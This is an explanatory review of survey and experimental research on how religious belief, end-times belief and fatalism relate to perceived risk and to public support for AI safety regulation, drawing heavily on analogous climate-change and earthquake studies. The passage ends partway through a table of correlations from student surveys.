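# Religious belief, fatalism and public support for AI safety regulation

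## What the beliefs are and how surveys measure them

AI safety regulation means legal duties that aim to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A law might require developers to test their systems, submit to audits, report incidents or pay for damage, or it might limit what they may build. In a democracy such laws need public support, which depends partly on risk perception, people's judgement of how likely and how severe the danger is.

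Religious and fatalistic beliefs could shape public support for AI safety regulation. Someone who thinks God will not let humanity perish has a reason to dismiss warnings about extinction, and someone who thinks nobody can stop a technology has a reason to ignore proposals for stopping it. Psychologists and political scientists have looked for such effects since the 1980s in attitudes to nuclear war, natural disasters and climate change. Direct evidence on AI is limited and only a few years old.

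### The beliefs

| Term | Meaning | Illustrative survey question |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity | How religious a person is | How important is religion in your life? |
| Providential belief | The belief that God governs events in the world, including whether humanity survives | Do you agree or disagree that God would never let human beings die out? |
| End-times belief | The belief that the end of the world which a religious tradition foretells is coming, often soon | Do you expect the end of the world that scripture describes to come in your lifetime? |
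| Fatalism | The belief that an outcome will happen whatever people do | Do you agree or disagree that if a disaster is going to happen, nothing people do will change it? |
| Technological fatalism | The belief that someone will build a technology whatever the public or governments decide | Do you agree or disagree that companies will build AI smarter than humans no matter what laws governments pass? |
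| Succession view | The view that AI replacing humanity would be a natural or acceptable step in evolution | If AI one day took humanity's place, would that be an acceptable next step in evolution? |

Religiosity is the term that surveys measure most often, but it is the least informative. Pollsters ask about belief in God, attendance at services, prayer, or the importance of religion, and one person's answers may not agree. Someone may pray every day but never go to church, or go every week only to please a spouse. A study may therefore find a link with attendance but not with prayer. All four measures also leave out the content of a person's beliefs. Two people who both call religion very important may disagree about whether God will prevent a catastrophe or cause one. Researchers who want to capture that difference have to ask about it directly, for example with the End of World Beliefs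 Scale.

Fatalism, whether religious or secular, is the belief that action makes no difference to an outcome, which is more than a prediction of that outcome. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. It found that 67% expected developers to build superhuman AI and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. At least about four in ten respondents must therefore have given both answers. These people expect the technology and still think rules are worth having, so it would be badly wrong to count everyone in the 67% as a fatalist.

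It can be hard to tell technological fatalism from an ordinary prediction. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, lists the inevitability of AI among the assumptions that participants shared. Its examples include Senator Richard Blumenthal's reply to experts who wanted a pause: "I don't think it's going to happen." Taken alone, that could be a guess about politics. It becomes fatalism when the speaker treats the guess as a reason not to try, which is how the analysis presents Blumenthal's reply.

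The succession view also differs, because it is a judgement that it would be good for machines to replace humanity. People can hold it without expecting this to happen, and people who do expect it may be horrified.

A person can hold any one of these beliefs without holding the others. A devout Christian who believes that God entrusted the Earth to human beings and will call them to account for it would score high on every measure of religiosity, yet her faith gives her a duty to act. An atheist engineer who is sure that competition between companies and countries guarantees ever more powerful AI is a thorough fatalist with no religion. Someone who believes the end times are near may still feel bound to protect her neighbours until they arrive.

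### From belief to support for a law

At least four questions separate a belief about God or technology from support for a law. Most people never spell them out, but answering "no" to any of the first three, or "not the government" to the fourth, is a reason to withhold support.

1. Is the danger real? Providential belief could enter here: if God guarantees human survival, then extinction is not a possibility worth weighing. End-times belief could push the other way, by making a worldwide catastrophe easier to credit.
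2. Is it severe? The succession view bears on this question. Its holder can accept every technical premise about machines displacing humans and deny that the result would be a loss. Some forms of end-times belief have a similar structure, because they treat the catastrophe as the way to something better.
3. Can action help? This is the question of efficacy, the belief that one's own action or a government's can change the outcome. Fatalism of any kind answers no. So does a providential belief on which the outcome rests with God alone.
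4. Who should act? A person may grant everything so far and look to companies, churches, families or God for the remedy. Trust in government matters most at this point, and religious communities differ widely in how much of it they have.

Religiosity could affect any of the four answers, in either direction, depending on what the person's religion teaches and whom the person trusts.

A providential believer and a technological fatalist might both oppose an AI law in a poll, but for different reasons. New evidence of danger might change the believer's mind, while the fatalist may already accept that evidence and would need a reason to think that laws can work. Researchers therefore look for mediators, the factors through which one thing affects another. If providential belief lowers support for regulation by lowering perceived risk, perceived risk is the mediator.

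*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 1,099 American adults who took part in the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey between May and July 2023. Respondents rated statements, four of which measured perceived risk, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.86 for "AI is likely to cause human extinction", just below the midpoint of 4, and 5.07 for the statement about possible harm to future generations.

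The researchers then built two measures of policy support. The first combined three statements about slowing AI development through public campaigns or government regulation. The second combined support for a ban on AI smarter than humans, a global ban on data centres large enough to train it, and a global ban on developing sentient machines. The averages were 4.79 and 4.71, both on the agreement side of the scale.

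The table gives the results of their full statistical model. Each number is the change in support, in standard deviations, that goes with a rise of one standard deviation in the factor on the left when the other factors stay the same. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread.

| Factor | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
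| Trust in government on AI | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |

Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of people's answers. Demographic factors, politics and exposure to AI accounted for only 6–8% of the variation. Adding the trust measures raised the figure to 20–28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%. A belief that changed how dangerous AI seems could therefore plausibly change support for rules. But the survey measured opinions at only one point in time, so it cannot establish causation. For example, a person who simply dislikes AI may agree both that it is harmful and that governments should ban it.

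The result for trust in government is less certain. Two of the three questions behind this measure asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is closer to efficacy than to trust. The measure's raw correlation with support for either policy was also close to zero. The positive link appeared only after Bullock and colleagues held trust in companies and in AI technologies constant, because people who trust governments tend to trust the other two as well. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found no association between trust in government and support for regulating AI, though people who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more. Two quite different surveys therefore found the link with perceived risk, but only one found the link with trust in government. Neither analysis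 included religion, so neither can show whether religious belief explains the differences in perceived risk.

### Confounding

A poll may find that religious people worry less about AI even if religion has no effect on that worry. A third factor, such as political party, can produce an apparent link between the two, which is called confounding.

In an invented example, a survey covers 500 conservatives, of whom 400 are religious, and 500 liberals, of whom 200 are religious. Among conservatives 40% are concerned about AI, and among liberals 70% are, whether or not they are religious, so religion has no effect. Yet 300 of the 600 religious people are concerned (160 conservatives and 140 liberals), or 50%, compared with 250 of the 400 other people (40 conservatives and 210 liberals), or 62.5%. It would be true to report that religious people are 12.5 points less concerned, but readers would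 wrongly conclude that religion reduces concern, when the gap exists only because a larger share of the religious group is conservative.

The usual remedy is to compare people who are similar in other ways, such as their politics. In the example, religious and non-religious people within each political camp show the same concern, so the gap disappears. Statistical models can make this kind of comparison for many factors at once. But if a religious upbringing leads some people to become conservative, and conservatism then lowers their concern, politics is a mediator, and holding it constant hides part of a real effect of religion. A single survey usually cannot distinguish this situation from the one in the example.

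Politics is a familiar confounder in data on climate change, but its role in views on AI varies with the question and the year. In September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, a gap of 24 points between the parties. Yet in a poll that ran from late May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of only five points. In the 2023 AIMS data, conservatives were slightly more in favour of bans than liberals in the model that did not yet include trust and perceived risk. A researcher who studies religion and AI therefore has to measure politics in the same survey, and cannot assume that its influence has the same size or even the same direction as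 in an older one.

### Agreeing with a statement and offering it

The questions in the first table share the weakness of suggesting the belief to the respondent. If a person agrees that God would never let humanity die out, the pollster learns that the person accepts the idea when it is presented, but not whether the person thinks of it when AI is in the news. To learn that, the pollster has to ask an open question, such as "What makes you more or less worried about AI?", and see who mentions God.

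Many more people usually agree with a statement in a survey than bring up the same idea unprompted. Some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer says. Others have never considered the matter and form an opinion on the spot, which may well happen with a subject as new as superhuman AI. The AIMS survey allows a small check on the tendency to agree, because it included both "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same sentence with "oppose". On a seven-point scale, consistent answers to the pair would add up to 8. The averages were 4.90 and 3.40, which add up to 8.30. This slight excess of agreement is too small to overturn the findings, but it is a good reason to include reversed statements.

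Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also shows that few people volunteer an answer that a survey doesn't offer. Interviewers asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33% chose AI agents, while only 2% volunteered that there would be no harm. On a separate question about whether AI could threaten human survival, 11% chose "not concerned at all", which was one of the listed answers. The two questions differ in substance, so the format cannot explain the whole gap.

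The problem particularly affects statements with religious or moral overtones. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) researchers asked Americans whether they agreed that humanity should not have the power to create AI, and 46.2% disagreed. The result is a useful measure of how people react to the idea, but it doesn't show how many of those who agreed had ever thought in those terms before.

Even so, people's opinions on AI are partly stable. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed 1,241 people twice in 2026, about four months apart. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.64 between people's first and second answers about AI's likely impact on the country. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position, and 0 would mean that the first answer gave no clue to the second. People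 can also hold a belief without mentioning it, because it is so basic to their outlook that it seems not worth saying. Agreement is therefore the better guide to which arguments a person will accept, while unprompted mention is the better guide to which arguments already influence their views.

### American opinion on AI in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans wanted AI to develop more slowly and under firmer rules. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), published in October, reports a survey of 2,140 adults interviewed in late September by AP-NORC, a polling centre of the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. It found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, a quarter thought the pace about right, and only 8% thought it too slow. Among Democrats, 76% said it was too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults wanted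 the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.

The Pew Research Center got almost the same figure under different conditions. It interviewed 5,119 adults in February and published the results in June as *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). In the survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Another 16% said they were not sure, so the majority does not seem to depend on pushing undecided people into an answer.

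In a poll released on 30 September, Quinnipiac asked directly whether people were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned, including 38% who were very concerned. More people, 86%, wanted companies to have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% were against. At least some of those who favour standards must therefore have other harms in mind. When asked what AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

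People begin to express doubt on the third and fourth questions, whether action can help and who should take it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Annenberg Public Policy Center researchers found in June and July that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. Many people apparently want the government to do more to regulate AI but doubt that it will do so effectively. In an Annenberg survey earlier in the year, 52% said the federal government should take the lead, 15% said the states should, and a third were not sure.

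Annenberg breaks down its results by party, age and use of AI, and Pew's report has chapters on age, gender, and race and ethnicity, but neither breaks down results by religion.

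## Climate change and the belief that God controls the Earth

Pollsters have compared religious groups' views on climate change for more than a decade, and some have asked directly whether God would let humanity ruin the planet. Their findings apply to AI only by analogy. Climate change unfolds more slowly than AI and divides the US political parties far more sharply. But the climate research includes a randomised experiment, which, unlike a poll, can show cause and effect.

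### How common the belief is

PRRI, an American institute that surveys religion and public life, has twice asked adults whether they agree that God would not allow humans to destroy the Earth. In *Believers, Sympathizers, and Skeptics* (2014), 39% agreed and 53% disagreed. In *The Faith Factor in Climate Change* (2023), a survey of 5,540 adults, 28% agreed and 70% disagreed. Agreement in 2023 was 46% among people who called religion the most important thing in their lives and 11% among those who said it was not important. No religious group had a majority who agreed. Agreement was also higher among Republicans (35%) than Democrats (22%), and among people with no more than a high school education (37%) than people with a postgraduate degree (15%). Isolating the effect of the belief therefore requires controlling for party and education.

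Fewer people accept a stronger version of the idea. In March 2016, researchers at Yale and George Mason universities asked 1,204 adults whether God's control of the climate means that humans cannot be warming the planet. According to *Polling climate change and God*, a summary by the National Center for Science Education, 7% called this definitely true and 9% probably true. Another 49% thought it probably or definitely untrue, 15% were not sure, and 20% said it did not apply to their beliefs. Agreement reached 30% among evangelical and born-again Christians and 26% among Republicans, but only 9% among Democrats and 1% among atheists and agnostics. Agreeing with the Yale statement means accepting an inference as well as a belief, since a person who trusts God to stop humans from destroying the Earth can still think that they are warming it. This may explain why fewer people agreed with it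 than with PRRI's statement.

If the belief that God controls the Earth alone determined how much people worry about climate change, the groups where it is most common would worry least. The table shows this belief alongside two other PRRI measures. The 2014 concern index combines whether people see climate change as a crisis with whether they expect it to harm them personally. The 2023 action scale runs from 0 (strong opposition to all six climate policies in the survey) to 1 (strong support for all six).

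| Group | God would not allow it, 2014 | Very or somewhat concerned, 2014 | God would not allow it, 2023 | Action scale, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic Catholics | 61% | 73% | 44% | 0.60 |
| Black Protestants | 59% | 58% | 46% | 0.61 |
| White evangelical Protestants | 45% | 35% | 35% | 0.41 |
| White Catholics | 38% | 41% | 24% | 0.53 |
| Religiously unaffiliated | 23% | 60% | 13% | 0.66 |
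| Jewish Americans | 22% | 53% | 24% | 0.62 |

In 2014, Hispanic Catholics were the most likely to believe that God would not allow the Earth's destruction, and they were also the most worried about climate change. This may be partly because more of them expected to be harmed. 43% thought climate change would hurt them personally a great deal, compared with 16% of white evangelicals. Among white evangelicals, the share who held the belief fell by ten points between 2014 and 2023, and the share who called climate change a crisis also fell, from 13% to 8%. If the belief had been the main thing limiting their concern, their concern should have risen as fewer of them held it.

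These comparisons between groups do not rule out an effect within each group. Hispanic Catholics who trust God to protect the Earth may still worry less than those who do not.

### Who brings up God

Few people who doubt climate change mention God's control unprompted. In 2014 PRRI asked sceptics, the 26% of adults who saw no solid evidence of warming, to explain their view in their own words. A third said they had noticed no change in their local weather or that it was getting colder. Another 18% pointed to natural variation, and 12% to weak or conflicting evidence. Only 2% of the sceptics, roughly 16 of the survey's 3,022 respondents, said that God was in control, according to Religion News Service's *We're awestruck about Earth, unsure about global warming*.

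The belief may affect people's views on climate change even though the 2% is much smaller than the 39%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 39% is a share of all adults and the 2% is a share of sceptics. The open question also asked why the Earth was not getting warmer, and "God would not let us destroy it" does not answer that well. A believer might well talk about cold winters when asked about temperature, and think of God only when the subject is catastrophe.

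Pew Research Center's *How Religion Intersects With Americans’ Views on the Environment* (2022) reports on an April 2022 survey of 10,156 adults. Pew asked those who saw climate change as a minor problem or no problem for their reasons, and they could give several. Of all evangelical Protestants, 29% said it was not a serious problem because God is in control of the climate. Only 38% of evangelicals were in the group Pew asked, so about three-quarters of those asked gave this reason. Slightly more said the world had much bigger problems.

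The 2% and 29% figures differ partly because the pollsters asked different people in different ways. Neither figure measures how much the belief changes people's concern about climate change, since people can cite a reason that had little to do with how they reached their view. To measure that, researchers have to compare people who differ in the belief but are otherwise alike, or try to change the belief.

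### Telling people who is in control

*Belief in Divine (Versus Human) Control of Earth Affects Perceived Threat* (2024), by John Kane of New York University and Samuel Perry of the University of Oklahoma, came out as a preprint in May 2024. NYU announced the journal version that September in *John Kane on the Link Between Religious Beliefs and Climate Change Attitudes* (2024).

Kane and Perry first used a PRRI survey that asked 5,321 adults whether they agreed that God would not allow humans to destroy the Earth. The more people agreed, the less likely they were to see climate change as a major crisis, to think that humans cause it, or to support policies to address it. The association remained after Kane and Perry controlled for religious, political and demographic characteristics. This is better evidence than a comparison of whole religious groups, but an unmeasured difference between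 people who hold this belief and those who don't could still explain the association.

Kane and Perry then ran an experiment on 3,333 adults, whose design they describe in *Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth's Future Saps Their Concern*, an article for general readers. They registered their plan in advance so that they could not pick a convenient analysis afterwards. They randomly divided people into three groups. One read an invented article reporting that religious scholars agree that God, not humanity, controls the Earth's future. Another read an almost identical article in which the scholars agree that humanity, not God, is in control. The third read nothing.

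People who read an article saying that God was in control were less likely to regard climate change as a major problem or crisis than people who read that humans were in control. They were also less likely to think that policy must address it, or to request climate information from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a government science agency. The policy result concerns the general need for action, and a person can accept that need and still vote against a particular tax or limit.

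Kane and Perry's article reports that the differences were statistically significant but does not give their size. With about 1,100 people in each group, even a gap of four or five percentage points between two groups would normally be significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the messages had an effect, but not that the effect was large.

Kane and Perry found that the article about human control had the stronger influence, and it made readers more inclined to see climate change as a threat. The gap between the two groups of readers therefore came more from this article raising concern than from the other lowering it. The title of their account, which is about concern being sapped, emphasizes the weaker effect.

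There is some doubt about whether the claims about God caused the effect, because each article also made a claim about humanity. Readers who learned that humans control the planet's future may have responded to that alone, because it implied that human action can make a difference. An article that never mentioned God might have had the same effect. If this is also true for AI, advocates of regulation could build support by telling people that the outcome depends on human choices, without disputing anyone's faith.

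Outside an experiment, people hear that God is in control from speakers they already trust. Kane and Perry quote Tim Walberg, a Republican congressman from Michigan, who said of God at a public meeting in 2017 that "if there's a real problem, he can take care of it." A pastor who repeats the idea for years may have more influence than an invented article that people read once, though churchgoers also hear opposing messages during that time.

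### Is it really politics?

Many researchers think that most of the difference in climate change views between religious and nonreligious people comes from politics rather than religion, since religious Americans are more often conservative and conservatives worry less about the climate.

Nezlek and Cypryańska (2022), in *An (Un)Holy Trinity*, measured distress about climate change, belief in God, and political orientation in four samples: 627 students at an American university, 628 Polish students, and nationally representative samples of 1,154 Polish and 1,098 American adults. In all four samples, believers were less distressed than non-believers, but with a few exceptions the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for political orientation.

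Among the American students, believers averaged 3.56 and non-believers 2.41 on a political scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). The students also rated four statements about their feelings from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning more distress. The adjusted columns estimate what the averages would be if believers and non-believers had the same politics.

| Statement | Non-believers | Believers | Non-believers, adjusted | Believers, adjusted |
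|---|---|---|---|---|
| I fear the consequences | 4.01 | 3.33 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| I worry about the future | 3.90 | 3.35 | 3.67 | 3.64 |
| It makes me feel anxious | 3.51 | 2.87 | 3.25 | 3.21 |
| I am concerned | 4.02 | 3.39 | 3.80 | 3.67 |

Gaps of more than half a point shrink to 0.16 or less, and none of the adjusted differences is statistically significant. Students who were not certain whether God exists answered much like the non-believers.

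Results from Pew Research Center support the same conclusion. In its 2022 survey, 42% of highly religious Americans called climate change an extremely or very serious problem, compared with 72% of the least religious. That 30-point gap shrank to 10 points after Pew controlled for party and demographic factors, while the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 54 points after similar adjustments. Among evangelicals, 78% of those who lean Democratic called the problem extremely or very serious, close to the 83% of all Democrats, compared with 17% of those who lean Republican. Religion still made some difference on the Republican side, where 34% of people with no religion held this view, twice the evangelical share.

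Nezlek and Cypryańska conclude from their four samples that nothing inherent in religious belief leads people to ignore climate change, and that the growing overlap of faith with conservative politics is responsible instead. Their data don't support so strong a conclusion, for two reasons. First, belief in God is a very broad measure, which covers both people who think God made the world and left it alone and people who expect God to regulate the climate. If only the second belief lowers concern, a study that combines the two groups will find little effect. Second, politics may be a mediator, in which case controlling for it hides part of religion's effect. According to the scholar Robin Globus Veldman, quoted in Religion News Service's *The white evangelical march toward climate disaster* (2023), many traditionalist evangelicals get a "double dose" of climate scepticism, from conservative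 politicians and media and from religious leaders who present conservative politics as the biblical view.

Kane and Perry's experiment avoids both problems. It tests belief in God's control specifically, and it randomly assigned the articles, so the groups had about the same mix of conservatives and liberals and politics cannot explain why they answered differently. The experiment shows that a message about control can shift opinion, but it doesn't measure how much of the existing gap between believers and non-believers such beliefs explain. The two studies are compatible, because most of that gap may well come from politics while the belief that God is in control has a smaller effect of its own.

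Religious beliefs may affect views on climate policy only among some people. Djupe and Burge (2022), in *Divine attribution?*, used a late-2012 PRRI telephone survey of 1,018 adults, which asked whether the US government needed to do more about climate change. They expected religious belief to make a difference among people who deny that humans cause the problem and almost none among people who accept it. They reasoned that people who think human activity is heating the planet will see human action as the obvious remedy, whatever they believe about God. To people who think the cause is natural or divine, government action looks pointless, so religious ideas can influence their answers more. The results supported this expectation well enough for Djupe and Burge to call earlier reports of religious effects "not wrong, but overstated."

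Some people attribute climate change to natural cycles, but AI is clearly built by companies. If the pattern in the climate data also holds for AI, religious belief should make the most difference among people who doubt that AI is dangerous, and little among those whom the technical warnings have already convinced. This is a guess, but a survey could test it by asking people about both their religious beliefs and whether they think AI is dangerous.

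### The end times and the value of the future

Believing that the world will soon end is different from believing that God will keep it safe, though both might reduce support for climate policy. *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance* (Barker and Bearce, 2013) offers an economic explanation for the effect of end-times belief. People must pay for climate policy now, but its benefits arrive decades later, so someone who doubts that the world will still be there has less reason to pay. Barker and Bearce found that believers in Christian end-times theology were less likely than other Americans to support policies to curb global warming. They also analysed attitudes to other policies, and concluded that people with shorter time horizons often resist short-term costs for uncertain long-term benefits.

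The size of this effect depends on when the benefit comes. Suppose a person thinks there is a 2% chance each year that the world will end. The chance that it survives any one year is 0.98, and the chance that it survives *t* years is 0.98 multiplied by itself *t* times:

- For a benefit 40 years away, 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45, so the benefit keeps 45% of its value.
- For a benefit 5 years away, 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90, so it keeps 90%.

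Suppose a law costs this believer $60 today and prevents $100 of damage. If the damage would come in 40 years, preventing it is worth only $45 to the believer, who should oppose the law. If it would come in five years, preventing it is worth $90, and the believer should support the law. Ignoring other reasons to prefer money now, someone who sees no chance of the world ending would support the law in both cases.

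End-times belief should therefore weaken support for AI rules less than it weakens support for climate rules, provided that people expect the danger from AI soon. A voter with this belief who expects dangerous systems in five years would discount the value of a safety law by only a tenth. If she expects them in forty years, she would discount it about as much as a climate law. The effect of providential belief does not depend on when people expect the danger, because a person who trusts God to prevent a catastrophe can trust him to do it in any year.

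Barker and Bearce's survey question does not fit their argument well. They asked people whether they believed that Jesus would return to Earth "someday", and 56% said yes, including 75% of Republicans. Carter (2013), in *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?*, an indignant reply from an evangelical writer, points out that orthodox Christians have held this belief since at least 381, when it entered the Nicene Creed. Carter is right that the question includes many people who do not expect the end soon. By Barker and Bearce's own logic, belief in a distant return should hardly matter. If the chance of Jesus returning is 0.1% each year, a benefit 40 years away still has 96% of its value. Either many of those who said yes expected a much earlier return, or something else, such as their politics, accounts for part of the difference.

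Pew Research Center asked a more relevant question, whether "we are living in the end times", and 39% of Americans said yes. Of these, 51% called climate change an extremely or very serious problem, compared with 62% of those who said no. The figure was lowest, at 40%, among the 14% of adults who also believed that Jesus will return and that the world will get worse until he does. These differences fit the argument that people who expect the world to end soon discount long-term problems. However, two-thirds of even this last group thought climate change was at least somewhat serious, and the comparison does not adjust for political party.

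Black Protestants are the hardest case for the theory. In the same survey, 76% of people in the historically Black Protestant tradition said that humanity was living in the end times, compared with 63% of evangelicals. Yet 68% called climate change an extremely or very serious problem, twice the evangelical share. PRRI's 2014 figures suggest one reason. Among Black Protestants, 74% took the severity of recent natural disasters as evidence of the biblical end times and 73% took it as evidence of climate change, so many must have said both. Among white evangelicals, the figures were 77% and 49%. People can believe that the end times explain a flood instead of a physical cause, or they can accept the physical cause and also give the flood a religious meaning.

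Fewer people see a sign of the end times in global warming than in natural disasters. Reason's *Is Global Warming a Sign of the End Times?* reports that about 14% of respondents to the 2016 Yale survey thought global warming was definitely or probably such a sign. PRRI found that the share of Americans who saw recent natural disasters as a sign of the end times fell from 49% in 2014 to 35% in 2023.

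### The duty to care for the Earth

Religious teaching also gives people a reason to act on climate change. Many Christians believe that God made humans stewards of the Earth. Pope Francis made this argument in his 2015 letter on the environment, and in a 2022 report the National Association of Evangelicals used biblical arguments to urge its followers to address climate change.

The belief that God gave humans a duty to protect and care for the Earth is far more popular than the idea that God will prevent disaster. Pew Research Center found that 80% of religiously affiliated Americans completely or mostly agreed that humans have this duty. Good Faith Media's *Political Affiliation More Influential Than Religion on Environmental Views* (2022) reports that the figure was 92% among the highly religious. Only 42% of this highly religious group called climate change an extremely or very serious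 problem.

PRRI's 2023 data show the same mismatch. Eighty percent of white evangelicals said that living up to a God-given role as stewards was an extremely or very important reason to protect the environment, but they had the lowest score of any major religious group on the climate action scale. Only 33% of religiously unaffiliated people said the same, and they had one of the highest scores. People who rated stewardship as very important were also more likely than others to agree that God would not allow humans to destroy the Earth, by 35% to 18%. Both answers may express a general religious outlook, or people may see care for the Earth as an everyday duty and its survival as God's responsibility.

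This duty is too general to settle what anyone should do about carbon dioxide. In the 2022 survey, 8% of people with a religion thought it morally wrong to drive a car with poor gas mileage. Seven in ten Americans who attended services at least once or twice a month heard little or nothing about climate change in sermons. Of those who heard at least some, 68% called the problem extremely or very serious, compared with 38% of the rest, though this may be because people choose churches that share their views.

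Congregations can misjudge their clergy's views on climate change when the clergy don't discuss it. ASU News' *Majority of American religious leaders silently believe in climate change* (2025) describes research by Syropoulos and Sparkman, who surveyed religious leaders and then asked nearly 1,000 Christian churchgoers what share of the leaders accepted human-caused climate change. The churchgoers underestimated the share by 39–45%. In another survey, churchgoers who were told the true figures became more likely to think their own leader would support action. Kane and Perry recommend working through religious leaders who are already concerned. They cite the campaign against hookworm in the American South about a century ago, whose organizers learned to enlist local clergy.

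Among highly religious Americans, concern about climate change again varies by party. Those who see it as an extremely or very serious problem make up 8% of all adults, and 59% of them are Democrats or lean Democratic. Those who are less concerned make up 11% of all adults, and 83% of them are Republicans or lean Republican.

Some of the resistance is to regulation itself. Two-thirds of evangelicals told Pew Research Center that stricter environmental laws cost too many jobs and hurt the economy, while about the same share of people with no religion said that such laws were worth the cost. More than half of evangelicals thought it extremely or very likely that the country would overreact to climate change with unnecessary rules. Someone who holds these views can plant trees and save energy at home out of a duty to care for the Earth, and still vote against a limit on emissions.

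## Religion and disaster risk outside the United States

Most evidence on the link between religious belief and attitudes to climate change comes from the United States, where religious conservatives often distrust regulation as well. If American politics fully explained the link, it should disappear in countries where churchgoing and party are less closely tied. Studies from other countries suggest that it persists in a weaker form, and that it depends on a country's wealth and on how researchers measure religion.

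### Climate change in 28 countries

Saunders, Pomati and Pidgeon (2026), in *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, analysed answers from about 34,300 people in 28 countries. The International Social Survey Programme, a group of national survey teams that ask the same questions, collected the answers between October 2019 and May 2023. Respondents rated how good or bad the effects of climate change would be for the world and for their own country. On the researchers' scale, 0 means extremely good and 10 means extremely bad.

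A Catholic in Japan has a religion of her own and also lives in a country that Buddhism and Shinto shaped. To separate these influences, Saunders and colleagues used a multilevel model, which treats each answer as a sum of parts:

perceived risk = baseline + effects of the person's traits + effects of the country's traits + unexplained country difference + unexplained personal difference

The model estimates the effect of personal worship mainly by comparing regular worshippers with non-worshippers in the same country. It estimates the effect of a country's religion by comparing similar people in different countries. It also holds constant political affiliation, education, income, age, sex, the sense that one's actions matter, and national wealth. The table gives the results in points on the 0–10 scale.

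| Comparison | Risk to own country | Risk to the world |
|---|---|---|
| Attends services once a month or less, rather than never | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Attends more than once a month, rather than never | −0.27 | −0.31 |
| Belongs to a religion, rather than none | not significant | not significant |
| Lives in a Buddhist- or Hindu-majority country, rather than a Christian-majority one | +0.55 | +0.38 (not significant) |
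| Supports the right or far right, rather than the left or far left | −0.81 | −0.85 |

People who worship frequently see slightly less danger than others with similar politics. The gap is about an eighth of a standard deviation, or about a third of the gap between right and left. This pattern is common, but the gap was close to zero in Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and China. It was among the largest in the United States and Australia.

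The result for a country's majority religion applies to all its residents, whatever their own faith. In a separate version of the model, people in a country that is 25% Christian rated the risk to their country about half a point higher than people in one that is 75% Christian. Saunders and colleagues suggest that Christian institutions have spread the idea that nature exists for human use, while Buddhist and Hindu ones stress harmony with it, but the survey did not ask about these ideas. With only 28 countries, few of them Buddhist or Hindu, some other difference between Asia and the West could easily explain the result.

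On average, belonging to a religion makes no difference to how much risk people see from climate change, because the differences in poor and rich countries offset each other. Religious people saw more risk than non-religious people in poorer countries, and the same or less in richer ones. For Orthodox Christians, the change came at a national income of about $16,300 per person. This is mostly because non-religious people's perception of risk rises steeply with national wealth, while that of Orthodox Christians barely changes. Saunders and colleagues think religion may give people in poor countries a reason to care about the environment, as science does in rich countries.

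The results also depend on how religiosity is measured. Saunders and colleagues cite earlier cross-national studies in which people who prayed more, or who called God important in their lives, were more concerned about the climate, the opposite of the result for attendance. Their own study is about perceived risk, not support for climate policy.

### Earthquakes as God's will

None of the 28 countries has a Muslim or Jewish majority. Researchers studying earthquakes have covered several Muslim-majority countries and asked directly about God's role.

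An earthquake in 1960 killed at least 15,000 people in Agadir, Morocco, about a third of the city's population. More than 40 years later, the geoscientist Tom Paradise and his colleagues interviewed over 100 survivors and about 200 of their children and other relatives. According to the University of Arkansas' *Risk Recall*, survivors said God had saved the devout, and suggested that some of the dead were hypocrites who drank alcohol or ate pork. Even among Muslims with a degree, a third said God had determined who lived and died.

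Paradise began the study because people he advised to reinforce their buildings often replied with an Arabic phrase meaning roughly "God is the answer". But most of the residents also thought that any concrete building would be safe in an earthquake. People who believe that have no reason to pay for steel reinforcement, whatever their religious views, so the interviews cannot show which belief led to the weak buildings.

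The table gives correlations between fatalism and other measures from surveys of students in three other countries. A negative correlation means that more fatalistic students tended to score lower on the other measure.

| Study | Students | Fatalism and perceived danger | Fatalism and preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon | 901 | +0.17 | −0.42 |
| Turkey | 246 | +0.16 | −0.17 |
| Aceh, Indonesia | 210 | −0.22 | not measured |

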